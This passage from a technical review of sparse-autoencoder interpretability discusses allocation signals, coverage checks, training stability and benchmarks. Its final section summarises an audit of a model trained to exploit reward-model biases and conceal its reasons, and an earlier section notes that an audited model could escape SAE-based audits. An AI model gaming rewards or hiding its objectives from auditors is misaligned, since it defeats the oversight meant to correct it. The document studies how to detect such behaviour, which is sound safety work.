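Braun and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a model's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for performance directly. This is a reasonable defence of the training objective, but a lower loss is still not additional, independent evidence that the dictionary contains the right features.

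The problem shows up in Karvonen's short fine-tune, which reduced the added loss much more clearly than it improved scores on *SAEBench*. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* cites a similar result from Lee and Heimersheim, who found that latents from end-to-end SAEs did not affect the model's output more strongly than latents from ordinary ones. Olmo and colleagues describe Lee and Heimersheim's proposed explanation that end-to-end SAEs lower their loss by using parts of activation space that real activations don't normally occupy. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence that training on KL divergence alone can send activations along a different path through the model.

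Olmo and colleagues also considered whether gradient SAEs merely learn directions with unnaturally strong effects. The strongest latents in gradient and TopK SAEs steered the model about equally well, which is good evidence against the simplest form of this problem. But steering isn't a fully independent test, because the selection rule favours influential directions. Human ratings are more independent, and they showed no clear difference between the two types of SAE.

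The reduction in dead latents also needs a control. Olmo and colleagues suggest that fluctuating gradients may revive unused latents by occasionally giving them a slot. If so, the gradients could help just by adding noise, even if they don't identify important features. Training another SAE with gradients shuffled among tokens would test this, because shuffling keeps the fluctuations but removes the information about each activation.

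### When the audited model sets the audit's coverage

Someone auditing a model might search a dictionary for latents related to deception or dangerous knowledge, but the audit covers only features that have latents. If the model's outputs helped decide which features get latents, the audit may miss features that don't visibly affect those outputs on the training text, since such features are unlikely to get latents.

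Behavioural tests have the same weakness, because they can reveal a feature only if it changes what the model does on the test prompts. One reason to look inside a model is to find features that these tests miss, and a signal based on the model's outputs gives those features the least weight.

As an invented example, suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of the features an auditor should worry about, and the SAE misses 20%. If the misses are independent, 2% of the features escape both. If the SAE misses every feature that the tests miss, 10% escape both, and the SAE has found nothing that the tests didn't. Estimating the combined coverage of two methods as if their misses were independent can therefore be very misleading when both depend on the same behaviour.

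A model whose training rewards looking harmless might also come to distort such a signal. No study appears to have tested this for SAE allocation, so it remains conjecture. Olmo and colleagues studied a different question, whether gradients are informative in ordinary GPT-2 models.

### Squared error also depends on the model

Ordinary SAE training also depends on the model. The activations come from the model, and squared error gives more weight to whatever is large and frequent in them. Simon and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which consistently large dimensions left 50 to 95% of latents unused in SAEs for many biology and vision networks.

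Picozzi also makes the more general objection that distances between activations depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Suppose someone doubles one dimension of an activation and halves the weights that multiply it. The model's outputs stay the same, but an error in that dimension now counts four times as much in the squared error. The output-based signal is less arbitrary in this respect. A latent's attribution doesn't change, because its component in that dimension doubles while the gradient halves.

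The evidence that squared error overlooks harmful errors is less clear than it first seemed. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* describes an experiment by Gurnee in which an SAE's reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than a random vector at the same distance from the original activation. But Lee and Heimersheim later found that SAE errors weren't unusually harmful compared with more realistic random vectors.

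The reply is correct but incomplete, because the two signals underweight different features. Squared error gives little weight to small components, even important ones, whereas an output-based signal gives little weight to any component that isn't affecting the output, however large it is. Squared error is therefore better suited to finding features that could matter in untested situations, since it counts a feature wherever it is present. This is a good reason to supplement squared error with output-based signals rather than replace it.

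### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest way to combine the signals is to set a minimum weight for each feature. In the earlier example with 100 latents, the rarest feature got 0.75 of a latent when its weight was 0.01. A minimum of 0.25 would raise this to about 3.7, taking roughly two latents from the most common feature and one from the next. But a minimum also protects directions that really are useless, like the one that took up 593 latents in Braun and colleagues' ordinary SAE.

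Researchers have tried versions of this for other reasons. Gradient SAEs keep a latent's ordinary score in the selection rule, and they performed worse when the gradient had too much influence. Karvonen found that fine-tuning on KL divergence and squared error together worked better than fine-tuning on KL divergence alone. Neither paper checked whether idle features kept their latents, which would be the floor's purpose.

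Another option is to cap the share of the dictionary that the signal controls. Reserving 10% of 65,536 latents for features with large effects on the output would leave about 59,000 for ordinary training. If the frequency of the rarest feature covered is inversely proportional to the number of latents, a feature would need to be about 11% more common to get one of the ordinary latents. The ordinary latents would need their own reconstruction loss, because otherwise they could come to rely on the reserved ones, and their allocation would then depend on the signal too.

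The distilled core in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* is in effect a very tight cap, since attribution chose only 0.3% of the dictionary. The paper doesn't use it as a safeguard or test which cap size works best. Reconstruction kept improving as the researchers let more latents into the core, but core latents didn't count toward the active budget, so some improvement would be expected just from having more latents active.

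A second dictionary, trained on squared error alone, gives more protection. An auditor can search both and look closely at latents that appear only in the second, since these may represent features that the output-based signal dropped. Braun and colleagues made this kind of comparison for research and found groups of latents with no close match in the other dictionary. Using a second dictionary requires at least twice the training and gives the auditor many more latents to read. Two ordinary SAEs also differ when they start from different random weights, so the auditor needs at least two dictionaries of each type to distinguish the effect of the signal from chance.

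The signal could also come from different text than the SAE trains on. For example, an SAE could train on general text while gradients from medical conversations determine the weights. This would help with features that are inactive in general text but active in those conversations. However, it requires guessing in advance where the features matter, as choosing the training data does, and the signal still comes from the model.

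Using another model would remove that last dependence, but gradients from one model can't be applied directly to another model's activations because the coordinates differ. Picozzi's results suggest some transfer is possible. A probe that sorted activations into eight semantic categories was 66% accurate when transferred to another model, compared with 72% on its own model and 12.5% by chance. Across ten models, the distances between predictions for different texts had an average rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.62 for the distances between middle-layer activations.

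This agreement is also a limitation, because models that make similar predictions may neglect the same features. The other model also wouldn't help with a feature that exists only in the audited model. AdaptiveK uses another model's ratings of text to set the active budget, but nobody seems to have used a second model's gradients to decide which features get latents.

The safeguard with the best track record so far is evaluating the dictionary on a measure not used in training. This showed that Karvonen's large improvement in loss added came with mixed results on other measures. It also strengthened the evidence for the distilled core, since training with the core reduced absorption, which the attribution score doesn't measure. Such tests take time to build, and some of those in *SAEBench* have turned out to be unreliable. They also gradually become less independent of training, because researchers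 who keep choosing the training method with the best score on a test are optimising for that test too.

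## Checking which features received latents

Reconstruction error and loss added are averages over tokens, so an SAE can score well on both while missing many rare features. Other checks can detect these missing features. The checks that take the least compute need only the finished SAE and some text, while those that take the most need several more SAEs.

### Firing frequencies and near-duplicates

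An auditor can start by running the SAE over a large sample of text and plotting how often each latent fires, with frequency on a logarithmic scale. The plot reveals dead latents, and also latents that fire on so many tokens that no single concept is likely to explain them. (The Gini coefficient compresses the plot into one number but hides where the imbalance lies.)

A latent that seems dead may just fire rarely, and the same is true of latents that don't fire within AuxK's 10-million-token window. A latent that fires on average once every 3.3 million tokens has a 5% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million. The kind of text sampled also matters, since a latent for pathogens may look dead on web pages but fire regularly on biology papers.

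Even when no latents are dead, ten thousand latents that each fire once in 100,000 tokens might represent ten thousand rare features or fragments of a few common ones.

The auditor can look for fragments by computing the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour's. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) counts distinct directions much as Bussmann and Leask did for their stitched dictionaries, with the same similarity threshold of 0.7. That threshold is too low for identifying duplicates, because at a similarity of 0.7 only 49% of one direction's squared length lies along the other, compared with 90% at 0.95. It therefore helps to count at several thresholds.

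The auditor should also check whether similar latents fire on the same tokens. Those that do are probably duplicates, while those that don't more likely divide up one feature. Bhalla and colleagues found that latents on the same manifold can point in quite different directions, so finding few close neighbours doesn't rule out crowding.

### Coverage of known concepts

The most direct check starts from a list of concepts, as Templeton and colleagues did with chemical elements and cities. For each concept, the auditor estimates its frequency in the SAE's training data, collects texts with and without it, and looks for a latent that fires on the first group but not the second. Sorting the results by frequency shows where coverage drops.

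A common matching score is $F_1$, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the latent's firings that are on texts with the concept) and recall $R$ (the share of texts with the concept on which it fires):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose 100 texts contain a concept. One latent fires on 60 of them and on no other texts, for an $F_1$ of 0.75. Another fires on the remaining 40 and on 10 unrelated texts, for an $F_1$ of 0.53. Together they fire on all 100 texts with 10 false alarms, for a combined $F_1$ of 0.95. A test that allows only one latent per concept would understate how well this dictionary covers the concept.

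*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* therefore matches each concept to a group of latents. Its method picks the latent that best matches the concept, removes the examples on which that latent fires, and repeats this on the remaining examples until adding another latent no longer improves $F_1$. The paper also subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same width, because a wider dictionary is more likely to contain latents that match a concept by chance.

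With few examples, a latent can seem to match a concept by chance. If latents fired at random on half of all texts, each would have a one in 65,536 chance of perfectly separating eight texts with a concept from eight without it. A dictionary of 65,536 latents would contain one perfect match on average. Real latents fire much less often, but it is still safer to choose latents on one set of texts and score them on another.

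The next table uses invented numbers to show why coverage needs its own test. Two SAEs have the same width, and the auditor has 100 concepts at each of four frequencies.

| Concept frequency (invented data) | Covered by SAE A | Covered by SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 tokens | 100 | 100 |
| Once in 100,000 tokens | 90 | 85 |
| Once in 1 million tokens | 20 | 66 |
| Once in 10 million tokens | 2 | 42 |
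| All 400 concepts | 212 | 293 |

If each missing concept adds 1 to the squared error on tokens where it occurs, and the SAEs reconstruct everything else equally well, then A and B have exactly the same average error, although B covers 81 more concepts. B misses five more concepts than A among those that occur once in 100,000 tokens, which adds 0.00005 to its average error. It covers 46 more that occur once in a million tokens, which saves 0.000046, and 40 more that occur once in ten million, which saves 0.000004. With 100 concepts per row, the difference between 90 and 85 could easily be due to chance, but the differences in the last two frequency rows are far too large for that.

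If a concept has no latent, the model itself may not represent it. A linear probe on the activations can help check whether it does. If the probe detects the concept on new texts but no small group of latents does, the information is in the activations and the SAE has failed to isolate it. If the probe fails too, the missing latent is weak evidence about allocation.

The test covers only concepts that someone thought to list, and a matching latent may respond to something that merely accompanies the concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* checks for the second problem by testing whether matched latents turn on or off as expected between two images that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is solid or striped. Wider dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes.

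### Retraining from other starting points

Another check is to retrain the SAE on the same data from different random initial weights. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them, but few latents were near that average, because many recurred in nearly every SAE and a smaller group in almost none. A few extra runs should therefore be enough to tell which group most latents belong to.

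The researchers called latents stable if they recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if they recurred in at most 5%. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. Deleting unstable latents also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable latents. Language-model explanations of unstable latents were more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents.

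As a group, the unstable latents spanned much the same part of activation space in every SAE. A classifier trained to pick out unstable decoder directions in one SAE worked about equally well on another. The SAEs seem to cover the same region but divide it up differently. So if a latent doesn't recur in another SAE, other latents there may still represent the same information. To measure allocation, it is better to repeat the coverage test on each SAE and count how many concepts have latents in all of them.

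Gerasimov and colleagues also built SAEs from the most stable latents of several runs. After brief tuning, these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs. But the discarded latents fire less often than average, so this selection could remove latents for rare features with little change in variance explained. Comparing coverage of rare concepts before and after selection would test for this loss.

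### When the most important latents don't recur

The latents with the largest effects on a model can be less stable across SAE training runs than live latents overall. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked latents by how much the next-token loss rose when they set each one to zero. In five of the models they examined, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, only 5 to 11% of the top 50 latents recurred in an SAE with a different random start, compared with 47 to 63% of all live latents.

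The cause is massive activations, which are enormous values in a few dimensions on certain tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models tested, 70 to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. Call it $u$, and let $e$ be any unit vector orthogonal to it. One latent with direction $u$ and strength 10 can reconstruct the vector $10u$. So can two latents with strength 7.07 each:

$$7.07\,\frac{u+e}{\sqrt{2}} + 7.07\,\frac{u-e}{\sqrt{2}} = 10u.$$

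Both solutions have zero error, and TopK doesn't penalise the larger total strength of the second. Since $e$ can be any orthogonal direction, it can differ between training runs. Deleting the first of the two latents leaves $5u - 5e$, which contains a large component that was never in the activation. This seems to be why such latents look so important. In four models, removing only the component orthogonal to $u$ from a top latent's contribution reproduced 88 to 100% of the average rise in loss.

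When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on latent strengths to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that recurred from run to run rose from 6% to 95%, with hardly any change in sparsity or reconstruction. In gated SAEs, which use partly separate parameters to determine whether a latent fires and how strongly, a similar penalty raised the share from 11% to 98%. Multiple latents still represented the dominant direction, and in the TopK SAEs the number partly aligned with it rose from 65 to 1,307, though most of these recurred.

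Before the penalty, the partly aligned latents made up only about 1% of the live dictionary. But on tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, they took about 63 of the 64 active slots.

The dominant direction also distorts variance explained. If it accounts for a share $w$ of the variance, the unexplained share $U$ is

$$U = w\,U_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

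When $w$ is close to 1, the error on everything else hardly affects the total variance explained. For Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in everything else unexplained.

A good remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, 73 to 99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred, and reconstruction of the other directions improved. If the SAE is already trained, the auditor can exclude from the importance ranking any latents whose squared cosine similarity to the dominant direction is at least 0.01. This gave similar recurrence rates of 77.5 to 96%.

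Methods that allocate capacity by importance could have the same problem and end up protecting arbitrary directions. The distilled core of 197 latents came from Gemma-2-2B, where Delisle and Tan found that 87% of the top latents recurred. Someone repeating that procedure on Qwen should deal with the dominant direction first.

### Intervening on latents

A latent can have the right decoder direction and still fail to detect its feature, because the encoder determines when it fires. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this on a toy network that compresses 32 features into eight numbers and represents 22 of the features well. In an SAE with four latents active at a time, each of those 22 features had a matching latent with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90. But two of the matching latents, both with absolute similarities above 0.999, fired on none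 of 500 inputs containing their feature.

In both cases, the network had stored two features in opposite directions. One latent lay along their shared line and fired for only one of them, but it counted as a match for both because the similarity measure ignored sign. In a worse SAE with 13 active latents, three of 18 matches were false for the same reason. Keeping the sign when computing similarity would remove all of these false matches.

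The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, reporting that up to 77% of features that passed the similarity test had latents that never fired. This figure comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the 22 best matches were latents that never fired. It counts all 22 matches, whether or not they reached 0.90, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as having reached it.

Bal recommends first checking that the latent fires when the feature is present, which takes almost no compute. The second check is to delete the latent and compare the effect on the feature with the average effect on other features. The third is to steer by forcing the latent on, and make the same comparison. The results can disagree, so successful steering is not evidence that a latent would work as a detector. Deleting the latents that never fired did nothing, but forcing them on in the right direction affected the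 matched feature 143 to 310 times as much as the others.

Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, estimating each concept's direction from eight prompts that contained the concept and eight that didn't. Only seven concepts had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5 to the estimated direction, and one of those latents never fired on its concept. For these seven, deleting the latent typically affected words related to the concept only 1.6 times as much as words for other concepts, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.3. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions.

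The other 76 concepts may still have had latents. A direction estimated from 16 prompts is noisy, and one latent was the nearest match for eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal leaves open whether that latent responds to many things or the estimated directions share a component unrelated to the concepts.

The choice of intervention can change which latents look important. Delisle and Tan also ranked latents by replacing each latent's strength with values from other tokens where it fires, instead of with zero. With this ranking, 83% of the top 50 latents recurred in the unmodified GPT-2 SAEs, but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B, so setting latents to zero doesn't explain all of the instability. Any intervention can also miss a latent whose feature is inactive on the tested prompts.

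### Comparing with a control

The checks so far describe one dictionary. To find out whether an allocation signal changed its coverage, the auditor needs control SAEs trained in the same way, with the same data, width, active budget and method of reviving latents, but without the signal. Each version needs several random starts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three SAEs trained with the signal cover 34, 38 and 41 of 100 rare concepts, and three controls cover 30, 36 and 39. The SAEs trained with the signal cover 2.7 more concepts on average, but one control covers more concepts than two of them, so the difference could easily be chance.

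Chanin used *SAEBench* to compare four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested levels, training each from three random starts. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each random start.

Scoring also adds noise, which Chanin measured by scoring the same SAE five times on a test in which classifiers use a single latent. Two SAEs would have to differ by 3.5 percentage points for the difference to be reliable with five datasets, but by only 0.4 points with 113. Vafaii and colleagues report a 1.5-point lead for BeFOND on a test with 113 tasks. That is above the 0.4-point threshold, but the threshold doesn't include variation between training runs.

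The comparison should also use a measure that the signal doesn't directly optimise, to avoid circular evaluation. Even a clear improvement over the controls doesn't show how many features both versions miss.

### Tests with known answers

Artificial data can show what these checks miss in a real model, because researchers know every feature in advance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 present at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and let 20 be active at a time, so it had the capacity it needed.

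When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about one token in 16 to one in 316,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

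The artificial benchmark *SynthSAEBench* is larger, and 10,880 of its 16,384 features are arranged in trees, where a feature such as "golden retriever" can be present only if its parent, "dog", is too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who created the benchmark, recommend training SAEs on it with only 4,096 latents, because a language model probably has more features than its SAE has latents.

The latents in the best SAEs had an average $F_1$ of about 0.88 as detectors of their closest features. Linear probes trained with labels scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained enough information to do better. The two averages aren't quite comparable, because the SAE score averages over latents instead of features. If ten latents detect the same common feature, each can score well while nine other features have no latent. The benchmark's uniqueness score measures this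 by dividing the number of different features that are some latent's closest match by the number of latents.

The benchmark also shows that reconstruction can improve for the wrong reason. Packing the features into fewer dimensions makes their directions overlap more. This lowered the variance explained by most SAEs but raised it for Matching Pursuit SAEs, even though they recovered the features less well. They appear to use accidental overlaps between directions to reconstruct activations with the wrong latents.

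The two studies disagree about which type of SAE is best. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs recovered features better than BatchTopK SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on the same benchmark with an active budget of 20, and TopK had an average similarity to the true features of 0.64, compared with 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.32 for BatchTopK. The training settings probably matter a great deal, as they did in Vafaii and colleagues' tests on this benchmark.

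Neither dataset contains very rare features. The rarest in *SynthSAEBench* occurs about once in 2,000 samples, so a standard run of 200 million samples contains it about 100,000 times. Good recovery on these datasets is necessary, but it doesn't show that an allocation method works for features that occur once in ten million tokens. Real features may also form manifolds, which neither dataset includes.

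### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues tested on real activations whether SAEs need training at all to score well on common metrics. They trained three versions of an SAE with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, keeping part of each random or close to random. The first had a frozen random decoder, and the second had a frozen random encoder. In the third, the decoder was trained, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents. Probing is the accuracy of classifiers that use one or five latents, and causal editing tests whether one attribute can be changed without affecting others.

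| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the paper's headline comparison, partly random SAEs scored 0.69 on probing against 0.72 for fully trained ones, 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability as rated by a language model. These figures use the best partly random SAE for each test, and no single one did well on all three. Across all the models and layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the random versions "match" the trained ones, but the differences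 are small enough that a good score alone is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's features.

The version with the restricted decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its latents can still move partway toward real features. A latent can have direction $0.8r + 0.6f$, where $r$ is its random start and $f$ is a real feature orthogonal to $r$. Its similarity to $f$ is then 0.6, while two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The latent's encoder is free to learn, so it could become a good detector of $f$. This may explain some of the version's success in causal editing.

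Korznikov and colleagues recommend training these partly random versions alongside any new type of SAE, and the same baseline would be useful when measuring coverage. If a fully trained SAE appears to cover 45 of 100 rare concepts and one with a frozen encoder appears to cover 40, most of the apparent coverage comes from having many latents to choose from.

### An audit for a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a case where an SAE helped investigators who didn't know what they were looking for. The researchers invented 52 biases for reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even in an omelette. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing these biases, then trained it to exploit most of them and hide its reasons. Four teams then tried to work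 out what was wrong with it.

Three teams found the answer, the fastest in 90 minutes with one researcher. That team gave the model the text "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE latents that fired. One latent fired most strongly on training documents about reward-model biases, and those documents explained the behaviour.

The SAE was only part of this success. The one team without access to the training data failed, while the other three found the answer by discovering the documents on reward-model biases. Anthropic later found the relevant documents equally well by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence. The sentence and the documents were both about unwanted AI behaviour, so this part of the audit didn't need the model's internal states.

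In another test, the SAE had a clear advantage over searching the training data. A search using a chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes. But when the model wrote such a recipe, latents for reward-model biases fired alongside those for cooking, and turning the bias latents on and off showed that they helped cause the model to include chocolate.

All of this required the SAE to have latents for reward-model biases. The extra documents probably helped, since they taught the model about the biases and gave the auditors text on which those latents fired strongly. A real hidden objective may arise without such documents, and its features may be much rarer in the text used to train the SAE. If those features had no latents, the same search would find nothing suspicious.

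Researchers could also use the 52 biases to check coverage, by training SAEs on this model with and without an allocation signal and counting how many of the biases have latents in each. Five of the biases would be especially useful because the model learned about them from documents but was not trained to exploit them. If an output-based signal tends to drop features that rarely affect behaviour, those five might be among the first to lose their latents.
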